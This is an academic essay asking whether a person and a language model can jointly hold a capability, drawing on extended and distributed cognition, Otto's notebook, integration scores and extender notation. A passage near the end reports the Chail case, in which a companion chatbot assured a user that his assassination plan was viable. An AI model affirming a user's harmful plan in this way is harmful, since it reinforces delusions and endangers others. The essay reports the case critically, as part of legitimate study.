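# Can a person and a language model together hold a capability? Extended and distributed cognition applied to human-model pairs

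## What does it mean to say that a person with a language model can do something?

The theories of extended cognition and distributed cognition both hold that some thinking extends beyond one person's head. Their founders had notebooks, instruments and ships' crews in mind. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and write text in reply, have since created a new kind of case, where a person and a model do something together and it is unclear which of them can now do it.

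Suppose a local historian finds a letter from the 1690s in a Frisian dialect. She reads no Frisian, but she knows who owed money to whom in the village and what people called the fields. She photographs the letter for a language model that handles old Frisian well, and it returns a fluent draft in which a farmer settles a debt with two red sisters. Nothing in print explains the phrase, but the historian recognises the Red Sisters as a pair of meadows and tells the model. It then revises the passage, along with a later sentence that it had mistranslated to fit the first mistake. After an hour she has an accurate English translation, which neither she nor the model would have produced alone.

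Perhaps she can translate the letter now that she has the model. Perhaps the model can translate it once somebody gives it the right facts, or perhaps only the two together can.

A *capability* is something a system would reliably succeed at if it tried, not just something it happens to do once. The *bearer* of a capability is the thing we can correctly say has it. A *pair* is one person and one language model working on a task together, whether or not they form a single cognitive system.

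A capability is similar to a *disposition*, a property that shows itself under certain conditions, as fragility does when a glass is struck. A glass can be fragile for a century without breaking, and the historian and her model may be able to translate letters that nobody ever shows them. It is hard to specify which conditions should reveal a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that striking a glass seems to be the right trigger for fragility, but it is unclear whether twisting or shaking also counts. Similarly, someone has to decide which requests, hints and reference books belong in a fair trial of translation. Some philosophers go further and treat an ability as simply a disposition to do something when trying to do it. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) examines this view and finds several problems with it.

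The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reserves the term "ability" for agents, so a glass has dispositions but no abilities. On that usage, one would have to settle whether a model is an agent, and then whether a pair is, before asking what either can do. This report does not restrict "capability" to agents. Its usage is closer to that of *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which distinguishes capabilities from mere behavioural tendencies and treats a capability as an underlying property that explains a system's successes and predicts new ones.

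### When a model can do something

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives a detailed account of capability for models alone. It adapts an old idea from the philosophy of action, that you can do something if you would do it were you to try. Roughly, a model can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The definition has since appeared in the evaluation literature, for instance in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025).

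Harding and Sharadin's precise definition is that a model M is able to X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across test questions: if doing X is the end that best explains M's output, then M succeeds at X. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method for sampling words from the model's probabilities, and any other software around the model. They count only the model's architecture and parameters as the model itself.

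They base this on three requirements, the first of which is reliability. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict is weak evidence that he can, because he might have guessed. They also imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. This program can't translate, even though it has a tiny chance of printing a perfect translation of the Frisian letter.

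An account must also separate competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it). Kevin makes mistakes in a badly lit room without losing his skill with vases. Similarly, models' scores are notoriously sensitive to the prompt, even though changing the prompt doesn't change the model. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, compare a child who fails a psychological test because she misunderstands the question with a model that cannot answer in the required format but gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Developers also often train models to decline harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often a model tries and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it does try.

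Last, the success must not be a coincidence. Kevin might be sorting the vases by wear, on a day when the battered ones happen to be the fakes. Similarly, a user might tell a model to output 57 whatever the question, then ask for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer would be right, but it would not be evidence that the model can add. To catch such cases, Harding and Sharadin propose changing the input in two ways. If you replace 23 with 24, a model that is adding should answer 58, while one that is following the instruction will still answer 57. If you instead replace the plus sign with the word "plus", a model that is adding should still answer 57, while one that is picking random numbers in the fifties will probably give a different answer. An output that responds to changes relevant to the task, and only to those, counts as an attempt at the task, whether or not it succeeds.

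Harding and Sharadin recognize that this is a thin notion of trying. The test cannot separate two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. It is also hard to apply to a model trained so thoroughly that it never attempts some task under any prompt. Such a model might succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it can't do the task. Philosophers raised the same objection about human abilities in the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin mention a repair but do not commit to it.

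### Three sentences

All of this concerns sentences of the form "M is able to X". Harding and Sharadin note that people also say "U is able to X using M", where U is a user, and that one sentence can be true when the other is false. Even if a model cannot create malware, inexperienced programmers may be able to do so using it. Harding and Sharadin left the second form to another paper, which does not seem to be out as of December 2026, though a version under a different title may exist. In their conclusion, they list an open question about when a model's having or lacking a capability implies anything about its users.

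We also can't infer that a system has a capability because the model in it does. Harding and Sharadin imagine a content filter that blocks every harmful answer a model would give. The model keeps its capability, but the system of model and filter lacks it, and presumably so does a user who sees only the filtered answers. Whether the capability is present therefore depends on whether we mean the model, the system or the user.

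The historian's case may add a third form, "the pair is able to X", but either of the other two forms might make it unnecessary.

Philosophers distinguish narrow abilities, which depend only on how a person is constituted, from wide ones, which also depend on her surroundings. In a related example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve but is in no position to do it. "The historian can translate the letter using the model" seems to describe a wide ability, which the historian loses when the connection drops. The ability is still hers, much as we say that the tennis player serves, not that she and her racquet jointly serve.

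Harding and Sharadin's analysis makes it just as tempting to credit the model with the ability. It treats the prompt as a background condition and lets a prompting strategy be any procedure for turning a test question into an input, so the historian counts as a prompting strategy. The model reliably translates such letters when the village facts are in the prompt, so by this analysis it can translate them. The analysis does exclude prompts that give the model the answer to repeat, but the historian supplied a fact about meadows, not a translation. However, no fixed list of facts will do for every letter, because someone has to notice each time which odd phrase is a local name. A good share of the skill is then part of the background conditions, and it seems strange to credit the model with that.

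The third form has a precedent in the literature on dispositions. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis imagined himself and a coloured disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if they came together. We can say that the disc is disposed to influence him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that "the two-part system" is disposed to respond to the meeting of its parts. Lewis held that in the simple case it does not matter which we say.

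Lewis contrasted the simple case with ones in which the meeting might itself change the dispositions of one party or both, and an hour's work with a language model can do that. The historian may learn enough Frisian to manage the next letter with a dictionary, in which case she now has the capability herself. Or she may learn nothing, while the conversation that the model draws on fills up with village names. She would then have to build the capability up again in a new conversation. The three sentences now lead to different predictions, so the question of who can translate the letter is not just about wording.

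Researchers who study models already accept that the bearer of a capability can be larger than the model. van Duijn and colleagues observe that a model may gain a capacity it lacks on its own when the software around it adds memory, tools or checking steps. In one of their examples, models that failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi played reasonably with added reasoning and verification. The harder question is whether the bearer can also include a person, and the theories of extended and distributed cognition differ on this.

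### Extending a person or counting a group

Extended cognition is the thesis that things outside a person's body can be parts of that person's own cognitive processes. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in 1998. Their best-known example is a man who consults a notebook as reliably as other people consult their memories. They argue that the notebook should count as part of his mind because it does the job of memory, and that its location is a poor reason to exclude it. On this view, the model, or the historian's use of it, would have become part of how she thinks. The capability would still belong to one person, but some of her thinking would take place outside her body.

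Distributed cognition, an approach within cognitive science, treats a whole group of people and tools as the unit that carries out a cognitive process. Edwin Hutchins developed it largely through his study of navigation teams aboard ships. The researcher follows information as it passes from one person or instrument to the next and asks what the whole arrangement computes. This doesn't require the researcher to attribute the result to any one member or to claim that anyone's mind extends beyond the person. On this approach, the historian and the model are two components in the production of a translation, and the researcher describes how information passes between them.

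Extended and distributed cognition support different claims about who holds a capability, though people often mention them together. If extended cognition is right about the historian, then "she can translate the letter" is true, and "using the model" adds no more than "using her memory" would. Only distributed cognition directly supports "the pair can translate the letter". An argument for one theory therefore doesn't automatically support the other's claim.

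### Performing well, being capable, being one system

Three claims about the historian and her model are easy to confuse: that the pair performs well, that it holds a capability, and that it is one cognitive system. Each claim is stronger than the one before it.

Scores measure how well a pair performs. Much of the interest in them comes from AI safety, where people worry about what a malicious person could do with a model's help. The usual term is *uplift*, which means how much more a person can do with access to a model than under a stated baseline. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) insist in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that the baseline should be a person with ordinary tools such as web search, because comparison with a person who has no tools would exaggerate the gain. The historian might have made some progress with a dictionary and a few free months, so whether "neither could do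 it alone" is true depends on which tools and how much time "alone" allows.

Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, the person's score with the model divided by their score without it. A person who scores 10 alone and 50 with help has an uplift of 5. If she scores zero alone, the ratio goes to infinity, which they treat as a flag that someone can now do something they couldn't do before. The flag doesn't show who did the work, since a novice who copies out the model's answer raises it just as the historian does. They therefore also want the model tested by itself, to distinguish collaboration from a model's output "relayed through a human". The term "uplift" also implies that the person is the bearer of the capability, because it describes a gain in what the *person* can do.

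Some results show that the person did more than relay the model's answer. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when a person and an AI system exchange information before deciding, they may settle on an answer that neither of them first proposed. The translation with the meadows in it was like that, though it was only one letter, translated on one afternoon.

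Saying that the pair holds a capability means that their success that afternoon was not a fluke. Harding and Sharadin's requirements apply here with little change, although they did not write them for pairs. The historian and the model should succeed on other letters from the village. A failure when she is tired or the prompt is clumsy should not count heavily against them. The translation should change if someone alters a sum of money in the letter, but not if she merely rewords her request. Even the thin notion of trying seems to fit, since the test depends on the outputs and not on how many parts produced them. The notion fits less well when the historian and the model disagree. If she wants a translation and the model declines to give one, the pair does not count as trying by this test, even though she is.

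On the account so far, a person and a model can hold a capability together without being one cognitive system. Two movers can reliably carry a piano that neither could lift alone, and we can predict fairly well which pianos will be too heavy for them. The capability belongs to the two of them together, but nobody concludes that they share a mind. Translation, unlike lifting, is a cognitive task, but two cognitive systems that send each other messages might still do it jointly. Showing that the pair is a single system requires an account of what makes several things parts of one cognitive process. Test scores cannot supply that account, so it has to come from theories of extended or distributed cognition.

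## Does a language model meet the conditions for being part of its user's mind?

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins its case for extended cognition with Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps at the bottom of the screen. It describes three ways a player could find out whether a shape will fit. She could rotate it in her imagination, press a button to rotate it on the screen, or, in some "cyberpunk future", use a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does.

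Clark and Chalmers think that rotating a Tetris shape with a neural implant is clearly as cognitive as rotating it in imagination. But pressing a button to rotate the shape on a screen sets off the same computation in a different place. Anyone who counts the implant and not the button seems to be relying on the skull as the boundary of the mind, and whether the skull is the boundary is the point in dispute.

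People do play this way. Clark and Chalmers cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players also turn shapes just to see whether they would fit. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to help somebody think. Pouring cement into a hole in a dam is not an epistemic action, because its purpose is to fill the hole.

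Clark and Chalmers draw the *parity principle* from such cases: if part of the world works as a process that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, then it is part of the cognitive process. They also require *coupling*. The person and the object have to act on each other and jointly steer what she does, so that removing the object would lower her performance much as losing part of her brain would. The coupling has to be reliable, which means that the resource is generally there when the person needs it. Some might object that real thinking uses only what we always carry with us, and a pocket calculator is easy to leave at home. Clark and Chalmers reply that the brain's abilities aren't always available either, for example during sleep or drunkenness.

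### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers then argue that beliefs, like cognitive processes, can be extended. Their example is two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. We explain Inga's walk by saying that she wanted to see an exhibition and believed the museum was on 53rd Street, and we think she believed this even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers want to explain Otto's walk in the same way. We could instead say that he only believed the address was in his notebook, but then we would have to mention the notebook when explaining nearly everything he does, which they call taking "one step too many".

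Clark and Chalmers rest their case on four features of Otto's notebook. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant. He can get at the information easily. When he reads an entry, he endorses it automatically. And the entry is there because he consciously endorsed it at some point in the past. They doubted that past endorsement was necessary, since people may pick up beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, and they treated only the other three as crucial. Clark later restated the conditions without it. *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) sets out this later version, in which the person should endorse what the resource supplies "more or less automatically", usually without scrutinising it, and trust it about as much as a clear memory.

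Clark and Chalmers offer these features as an account of extended *belief*. Their account of Tetris relies only on parity and coupling, and doesn't require the player to endorse the rotated block. Translating an unfamiliar letter seems closer to rotating a block than to knowing an address, because it is something a person does with new material. A model might therefore be a poor store of beliefs and still take part in the process by which someone translates. Clark's later version makes this distinction easy to miss, because it applies the conditions on trust to any outside resource that might belong to a person's cognitive system.

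### Two users

Suppose the historian with the Frisian letter keeps using the same chat assistant every working day for two years. The assistant has a memory, which means that software saves notes from her conversations and inserts those that seem relevant into later prompts. After two years, the notes cover the Red Sisters and several hundred other local names. Her nephew owns a flat in Groningen and uses a chat model without memory about twice a year, when a letter arrives from the Dutch tax office.

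The nephew fails the test of constant use. Clark and Chalmers say we would be much less likely to credit Otto with a standing belief if he consulted a guidebook only once. The nephew doesn't have standing beliefs about Dutch tax merely because a website could explain it to him. Clark and Chalmers also expected the Internet to fail on several counts, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That exception covers more people than it did in 1998. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a Pew survey in which 31% of adults said they interact with AI several times a day.

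The nephew's infrequent use of the model matters less for what he can *do* than for what he believes between uses. Clark and Chalmers imagine plugging extra memory modules into the brain, and they hold that the processes involving a module are fully cognitive while it is plugged in. By that reasoning, the nephew's thinking may extend into the model for a quarter of an hour twice a year. He would also reliably cope with the next letter if he tried, which is what having a capability requires.

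The historian passes the test of constant use, at least for old Frisian, since she would not attempt a reading without the assistant. Access is easy too, and an occasional lost connection matters no more than Otto being without his notebook in the shower. But stored notes can go missing in a way that notebook entries don't. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes Digital Andy, a system built to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. Passages from 58 of his publications are stored in a database outside the model. When someone asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and puts them in the prompt. This is *retrieval-augmented generation*, and memory in a chat assistant can work in much the same way. Digital Andy could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when the app searched single paragraphs, but not when it searched whole sections,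 because the other material in the section obscured the mention of Lolo.

The note about the Red Sisters could likewise be in the historian's store but not reach the model on the day it matters. Clark and Chalmers say they might hesitate to ascribe a belief to someone who struggles to retrieve it and only sometimes succeeds. The historian doesn't struggle, but her case may be worse because she cannot see which notes the software has left out.

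Smart and colleagues asked whether the database extends the *model*, and they concluded that in Digital Andy it does not. Otto opens his notebook himself because he wants to go to the museum, whereas in Digital Andy the app runs the search and the model only receives the results. The three researchers disagree about how much this matters. The historian does better on this test than the model did, because she starts each exchange for her own reasons and the answer affects what she does next.

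In newer systems, however, the model can start a search itself when its own answer looks likely to be poor, and Smart and colleagues think such a model has a better claim to be extended. This makes it less obvious whether the model extends the user or the user extends the model. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's proviso that in extended cognition the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element". If an assistant ran its own searches for an hour and the historian then only had to answer one question about a field, it would be hard to call the assistant an extension of her.

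### Answers that nobody wrote down

Otto wrote every line in his notebook. The historian dictated some of her assistant's notes, and these come close to meeting the condition of past endorsement. The software condensed other notes from her conversations, and she has never read them. The model translates the letter she opened this morning on request, so the translation is not among the stored notes.

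Clark's later version, which doesn't require past endorsement, counts these fresh answers as part of the historian's mind, but it seems to count too much. If she uses the assistant constantly, can easily access it and accepts what it produces, she would already believe the answer to every question she might ask it, including the meanings of thousands of Frisian words she has never come across. Critics of the extended mind call this cognitive bloat. It is a good reason to deny that the model's answers are her beliefs before she gets them, but it doesn't count against her being able to translate. Anyone who can add can add two numbers she has never seen together, and we don't expect a capability to consist of answers that someone has already approved.

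Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a new category for work of this sort, "midtended" cognition. It lies between intended creation, which a person steers from within, and extended processes, which bring in elements from outside the body. The term describes part of the historian's case. She steers the translation, but she had no intention of writing most of its sentences until she read them.

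Otto also finds the same entry each time he opens his notebook. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently. This is a difficulty for extended belief. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto whose notebook puts the museum on 51st Street, and who therefore believes it is there. If Otto's entry read 53rd most times he opened the notebook and 51st the rest, it would be unclear what he believed before he looked. Whether a pair has a capability depends on how often its answers are right, and two good translations can differ in wording, but other variation does more harm. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which models ran a simple simulated business, and in some runs every model fell into a loop of failure and never recovered. Models have become much steadier on long tasks since then, but the historian can still find out how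 much her assistant varies only by asking it the same thing more than once.

The provider may replace the model overnight. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and they leave the question open. They do say that Inga keeps her belief even though a surgeon might tamper with her brain. By the same reasoning, the provider's power to change the assistant does not disqualify the assistant. An actual replacement may also make little difference if the saved notes carry over and the new model handles Frisian as well as the old one, much as Otto could copy his entries into a new notebook. But the historian has learned over two years where the old model tends to go wrong, and the new one may make different mistakes.

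### Trusting without checking

The remaining condition is automatic endorsement, which Otto meets because he trusts his notebook without checking it. Margondai and colleagues argue that the historian can meet it only by accepting whatever the model produces, which they regard as the main mistake in teams of people and AI. If she checks the output, she is using the model well but fails the condition. They conclude that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended".

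They base their case for checking on calibration, the match between how sure a model sounds and how often it is right. They cite a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which models mostly reported 80 to 100% confidence, whether or not they were correct. Those models are old, and the dilemma gets weaker as models improve. If an assistant were right about Frisian as often as Inga is right about addresses, trusting it without checking would be no more careless than trusting a clear memory. Still, a mistranslation in fluent English looks just like a correct translation, and the historian caught the error about the two red sisters only because she knew the fields.

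Margondai and colleagues apply the condition to cognitive processes in general, which fits Clark's later version better than the 1998 paper. People often check their own thinking. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper and then checks the carrying is still thinking with the paper, and the checking seems to be part of the same thinking. So the dilemma counts against the idea that the model's answers are automatically the historian's beliefs, but much less against the idea that the model takes part in her translating.

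In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that humans by nature build hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Clark says that outside information counts as part of your extended mind if it is properly integrated with what the "bio-core" knows, and that he expects people to routinely extend their minds with personalised AI. Someone who holds this view can answer the dilemma by saying that people learn when to trust a model and when to doubt it, until both become second nature.

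There is some evidence that people can learn when to rely on a model. *The psychology of learning with generative AI in foreign language education*, a review of 51 studies, reports that the more productive learners adjust their reliance on AI according to how reliable it seems, what the task is and how serious a mistake would be. This may not be why they are productive, since better students may also be better at judging when to rely on AI. For the historian, learned trust would mean accepting verb endings without a thought and stopping at any phrase that might be a place name. That seems to meet the "more or less automatically" condition, but it works only while the model keeps making errors in the same places.

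Retrieval might help too. If the historian has vetted the documents in the store, she has some reason to accept answers that draw on them, but it is hard to know which answers do. When Smart and colleagues switched retrieval off and merely told the model to impersonate Clark, it still did nearly as well on some of their 20 test questions, presumably because its training data included his work. They did find signs that retrieved passages affected the answers. For instance, without them the model discussed a puzzle called the Dark Room Problem but didn't connect it with predictive processing, a theory of the brain that is prominent in Clark's work. But they allow that the influence may vary from one question to the next, so the historian can't tell which sentences she can safely accept just by vetting the store.

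Oliveira proposes a further condition, *maintainability*. The person must keep evaluating the outside component for as long as it belongs to the system, and drop it if it stops being reliable, trustworthy or accessible. Without this condition, a model that once met the others would remain part of the system permanently. Maintainability deals with replaced models better than anything in the 1998 paper does. However, Oliveira wants the evaluation to be constant, which is hard to reconcile with endorsing answers automatically.

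The condition makes more sense as an occasional inspection. Each time the provider changes the model, the historian could spend a morning testing it on old letters whose translations she is sure of, and then go back to trusting it. Oliveira also says that if the AI takes over the evaluating, it must remain subordinate to the person and have an off switch, but the switch helps only if somebody notices when to use it.

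### Noticing the tool

People who are very good with a tool often stop noticing it. Philosophers call such a tool *transparent*, because the user's attention passes through it to the task. *The reappearing tool* (Wheeler, 2018) traces the idea to Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty. A language model can be transparent in this sense even if its workings are obscure. Designers have often treated transparency as a mark of good design, and some philosophers have held that a tool must be transparent to be part of someone's mind.

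Wheeler argues that smart artefacts (those with AI in them) raise problems about knowledge that should make us reconsider the drive for transparency, at least in some cases. The historian's first draft is an example, because its second mistake agreed with its first and made the passage coherent. If she had stopped noticing the model by then, the draft would still have said that the farmer owed money to two women. If transparency is necessary for extension, and a good smart tool should keep its user aware of it, then a well-designed language model should not become part of its user's mind.

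Smart, Andrada and Clowes, in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, deny that a resource must be transparent to extend the mind. They also doubt that facts about experience can settle which outside resources are part of a mind. Defenders of the requirement have replied that a person can attend to an object and still use it transparently. If so, flagging a doubtful phrase would not by itself exclude the assistant from the historian's thinking. Wheeler's advice to designers is compatible with either reply, since he can be right about how to build the assistant even if transparency settles nothing about the mind.

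### When the tool does what no brain does

The parity principle works best when the outside process resembles something that brains do. Rotating a shape on a screen fits well, because people also rotate shapes in their heads. A language model's part in the historian's work is harder to place. People translate too, but no person learns a language as a model does. Margondai and colleagues report that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. It is therefore hard to judge whether we would call the model's process cognitive if it went on in someone's head, because we have no human example to compare it with.

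Whether a language model satisfies the parity principle depends on how strictly we compare it with the brain. If an outside process has to work the same way as its counterpart in the brain, a model almost certainly fails, but so does Otto's notebook. Oliveira reports that Clark came to treat the principle as a "veil of ignorance", under which we judge what a component contributes without knowing whether it is inside or outside the head. A model may well pass this looser test, though we would still need some idea of what makes a contribution cognitive.

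John Sutton and Richard Menary emphasize *complementarity*: an outside resource adds something the brain lacks, and the two together do what neither would do alone. On their view, the resource need not resemble anything in the brain. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, gives the example of actors at the Globe Theatre, who had to keep an enormous number of parts ready and used props, plot diagrams and their positions on the stage to remember them. The stage was useful because it worked differently from the actors' own memories. *From computers to cultivation* compares both principles and gives pencil and paper as an example of complementarity, because they let us multiply far larger numbers than we otherwise could.

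Complementarity fits the historian and her assistant fairly well, since she supplies the fields and the debts and it supplies the grammar. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) recommends a similar division, in which people keep the goals and the judgement while AI finds patterns on a large scale. It also warns of "cognitive surrender", where people hand over authority about what to believe without reflecting on it. A historian who did this would no longer contribute anything the model lacks, so the model would have nothing to complement.

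But many things complement our brains, including libraries and bus timetables, and nobody wants to count them all as parts of a mind. Robert Wilson and Clark, quoted in *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, therefore describe the inner and outer contributions as "deeply integrated" as well as distinct. Whether a language model can be part of its user's mind then depends largely on what counts as integration.

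### Degrees of integration

Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, divides integration into eight dimensions, all matters of degree. Osler, who uses a later version of the list, contrasts Otto's notebook with a metro map in a city you are visiting for a few days. The map is useful and you may consult it constantly, but you didn't write it, it isn't tailored to you, and you will have no use for it next week. Otto's notebook is far more tightly integrated, and many cases fall in between.

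The table scores the historian and her nephew from 0 (none) to 3 (high). The numbers are rough and only for illustration.

| Dimension | What it concerns | Historian | Nephew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | How much passes between person and model, and in which directions | 3: long exchanges, with corrections both ways | 1: one letter in, one explanation out |
| Reliability | Whether the model is there when needed | 3: open all day | 2: available, seldom opened |
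| Durability | How long the relationship lasts | 2: two years, but the provider has replaced the model twice | 0: ends with each letter |
| Trust | How far the person accepts the output | 2: high for grammar, low for place names | 3: accepts all of it |
| Procedural transparency | How little attention it takes to use the model | 3: she no longer thinks about prompts | 1: he rewrites his question several times |
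| Informational transparency | How easily the person can interpret the output | 3: she can see which phrases look odd | 2: clear English, unfamiliar tax terms |
| Individualisation | How far the model is adapted to this person | 3: hundreds of saved local names | 0: none |
| Transformation | How far using it has changed the person's own thinking | 2: she reads letters with an eye for names the model will miss | 0: none |

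Adding up the columns would require weighing personalisation against trust, so it is better to compare the scores row by row. The historian scores far higher on most rows, but the nephew scores higher on trust because he has no means of checking anything. If automatic endorsement were decisive, he would have the better claim to an extended mind, which seems wrong. On a graded view, the historian's scepticism about place names lowers only one of her eight scores.

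The scores also depend on both the person and the model. The historian and her nephew could be using the same model, so facts about the model alone can't settle whether it is part of its user's mind. The answer may also differ between tasks for the same person. If the historian used the model for her taxes, she would probably score much like her nephew.

High integration can be bad for the person. Osler discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 spent weeks telling a companion chatbot about his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot assured him that he was well trained and that the plan was viable, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler argues that false beliefs like his can spread across a person and a chatbot much as a memory can, and that the problem is worse when the chatbot also seems like someone who agrees. The personalisation and trust that would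 help the historian translate also helped sustain Chail's delusion.

Clark and Chalmers accepted that intermediate cases may have no definite answer, and Osler thinks that cognition is always distributed to some degree. The scores don't settle the more basic question of whether outside resources can ever be part of a person's thinking. On the *embedded view*, they only cause and support it. Someone who holds this view could accept every number in the historian's column, because Heersmink's framework covers embedded systems as well as extended ones.

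## Is the model an extension of the person, a partner or a replacement?

Heersmink's dimensions measure how closely a person and a model work together, but they don't determine the model's role. The historian might think with the model as she does with a pencil, work with it as she would with a colleague, or leave the translation to it. Who can translate the letter depends on which of these she does.

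Hernández-Orallo and Vold introduced a notation for these relations in *AI Extenders* (2019), nearly four years before ChatGPT came out. Most discussion of AI then concerned machines that do tasks by themselves, and they wanted to draw attention to AI that people think with. They define a *cognitive extender* as a physical or virtual thing outside the person that is coupled to her and improves her thinking, such that "all – or more than – its positive effect" is lost when it is absent.

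The definition excludes some other aids to thinking. A drug that sharpens attention isn't an extender because it works inside the head, and neither is a rule of thumb once you have learned it. If you send a whole novel to a translation program and collect the result, you have outsourced the work, because you and the program don't interact while it runs.

### What is left when the model is gone

Suppose the historian could once work out 2 letters in 20 with a dictionary, and with the assistant she manages 18. The assistant's positive effect is 16 letters. Then the provider goes out of business. If she falls back to 2, she has lost the whole effect and the assistant was an extender. If she falls to 0 because she no longer knows how to use the dictionary, she has lost more than the whole effect. Hernández-Orallo and Vold discuss this as atrophy and point out that it is a danger only when the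 person has to manage without the extender. If she still manages 18, she has *internalised* what the assistant did.

The most likely outcome is somewhere in between, and the definition handles it badly. If she manages 7 letters because two years of reading drafts taught her some Frisian, she has lost 11 of the 16, and on a strict reading the assistant was never an extender. It would be odd if teaching her something stopped a tool from being part of her thinking. It seems better to apply the definition only to the benefit that disappears, so that the assistant extended her ability by 11 letters and taught her to manage the other 5 herself.

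In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger says that whether something is part of human cognition could depend on what happens if you take it away. But a loss only shows that the person relied on the thing. Someone who holds the embedded view also expects the historian to fall from 18 letters to 2. Her nephew would lose everything the chat model does for him if it vanished, though he contributes almost nothing when he uses it. So to count as part of someone's cognition, a model must also meet the requirement of coupling.

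### Four ways to get a letter translated

In the notation, A is the person and E is the AI system. A[E] is a person extended by the system, A+E is the two as a collective, and A←E is a person whom the system has replaced or overridden. A superscript E on the A marks a person who has internalised what the system does and no longer needs the system.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation as their example. Someone who feeds in a text and accepts whatever comes out can hardly do better than the program, because she adds nothing. If she studies the output and picks up elegant turns of phrase, she is internalising the program's methods. If she uses the system regularly and interactively, she learns where it fails, divides the work accordingly and corrects sentences that make no sense. They expect that someone who knows even a little of the languages will then translate much better than either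 she or the system could alone, but they report no measurements.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold don't give a collective version of the historian example, but in one, the historian and the system could each translate half the letters, or each translate all of them and then compare. They accept that such a collective may achieve more than the sum of its parts, but deny that it is extension, because the AI isn't designed to change how the person thinks.

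| Relation | How the letter gets translated | Bearer of the capability |
|---|---|---|
| A[E], extended | She works through it with the system, phrase by phrase, and corrects it where she has learned to expect mistakes | The person |
| A+E, collective | She and the system each produce a version and then settle the differences | The pair |
| A←E, replaced | She pastes it in and prints the result | The model |
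| Internalised | She translates it herself, using what she learned from the system | The person, without the model |

The last column is an inference, since Hernández-Orallo and Vold weren't asking who holds a capability. But they do say that whatever A[E] creates should be the property of A alone, whereas the members of A+E would share what they create. They also say that extension concerns how A operates "as an individual". If we treat capabilities in the same way, we should say "the pair can translate the letter" only when we mean the collective. Someone who thinks the model has become part of the historian's mind should say that *she* can translate it.

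An hour's work may fall in more than one row. The historian might accept the verb endings without checking them, correct the passage about the meadows, and learn the Frisian word for "debt". She would then have let the model replace her on the grammar, used it as an extender on the meaning, and internalised one word. The notation therefore describes parts of a task better than it describes people or products.

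### Extenders that work through the night

Hernández-Orallo and Vold call the system's lack of autonomy "crucial" for counting its use as extension rather than collaboration. They don't argue for this at length, but the reason is presumably that a system pursuing a task by itself is a second party to it. In 2019 a translation program did nothing until someone gave it a text. Language models now also work as *agents*, taking a goal and carrying out a long series of steps towards it without further help.

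Suppose the historian gives an agent 300 letters one evening and goes home. Overnight it transcribes the photographs, drafts translations, and returns to the early letters when a later one clears up a word. In the morning she has a complete edition. It would be strange to say that she translated the letters, so Hernández-Orallo and Vold seem to be right about this case. But that afternoon she may go through one difficult letter with the same model, phrase by phrase, as before. Whether the model is autonomous depends on how she uses it, so we can't sort models into extenders and agents once and for all. Hernández-Orallo and Vold partly accept this, since they say an online translation service may be an extension or fully external depending on the coupling.

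*Extended Creativity* (2025) distinguishes a system's autonomy, or how independently it runs, from its agency, or how much it influences the result. The overnight agent has a great deal of autonomy, but it has little influence if the historian throws the edition away. A phone keyboard has almost no autonomy, yet the word it suggests can change what someone writes.

One reason to doubt that an extender must lack autonomy is that much of the brain also runs unsupervised. The historian doesn't steer the process that turns ink marks into letters, and a forgotten name may come back to her an hour after she has stopped trying to remember it. By the parity principle, then, running without supervision shouldn't exclude a process from her thinking. But her visual system doesn't choose what to pursue. If the overnight agent finds an illegible page and decides to email the archive for a better scan,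 it is behaving much more like a research assistant than like part of her visual system.

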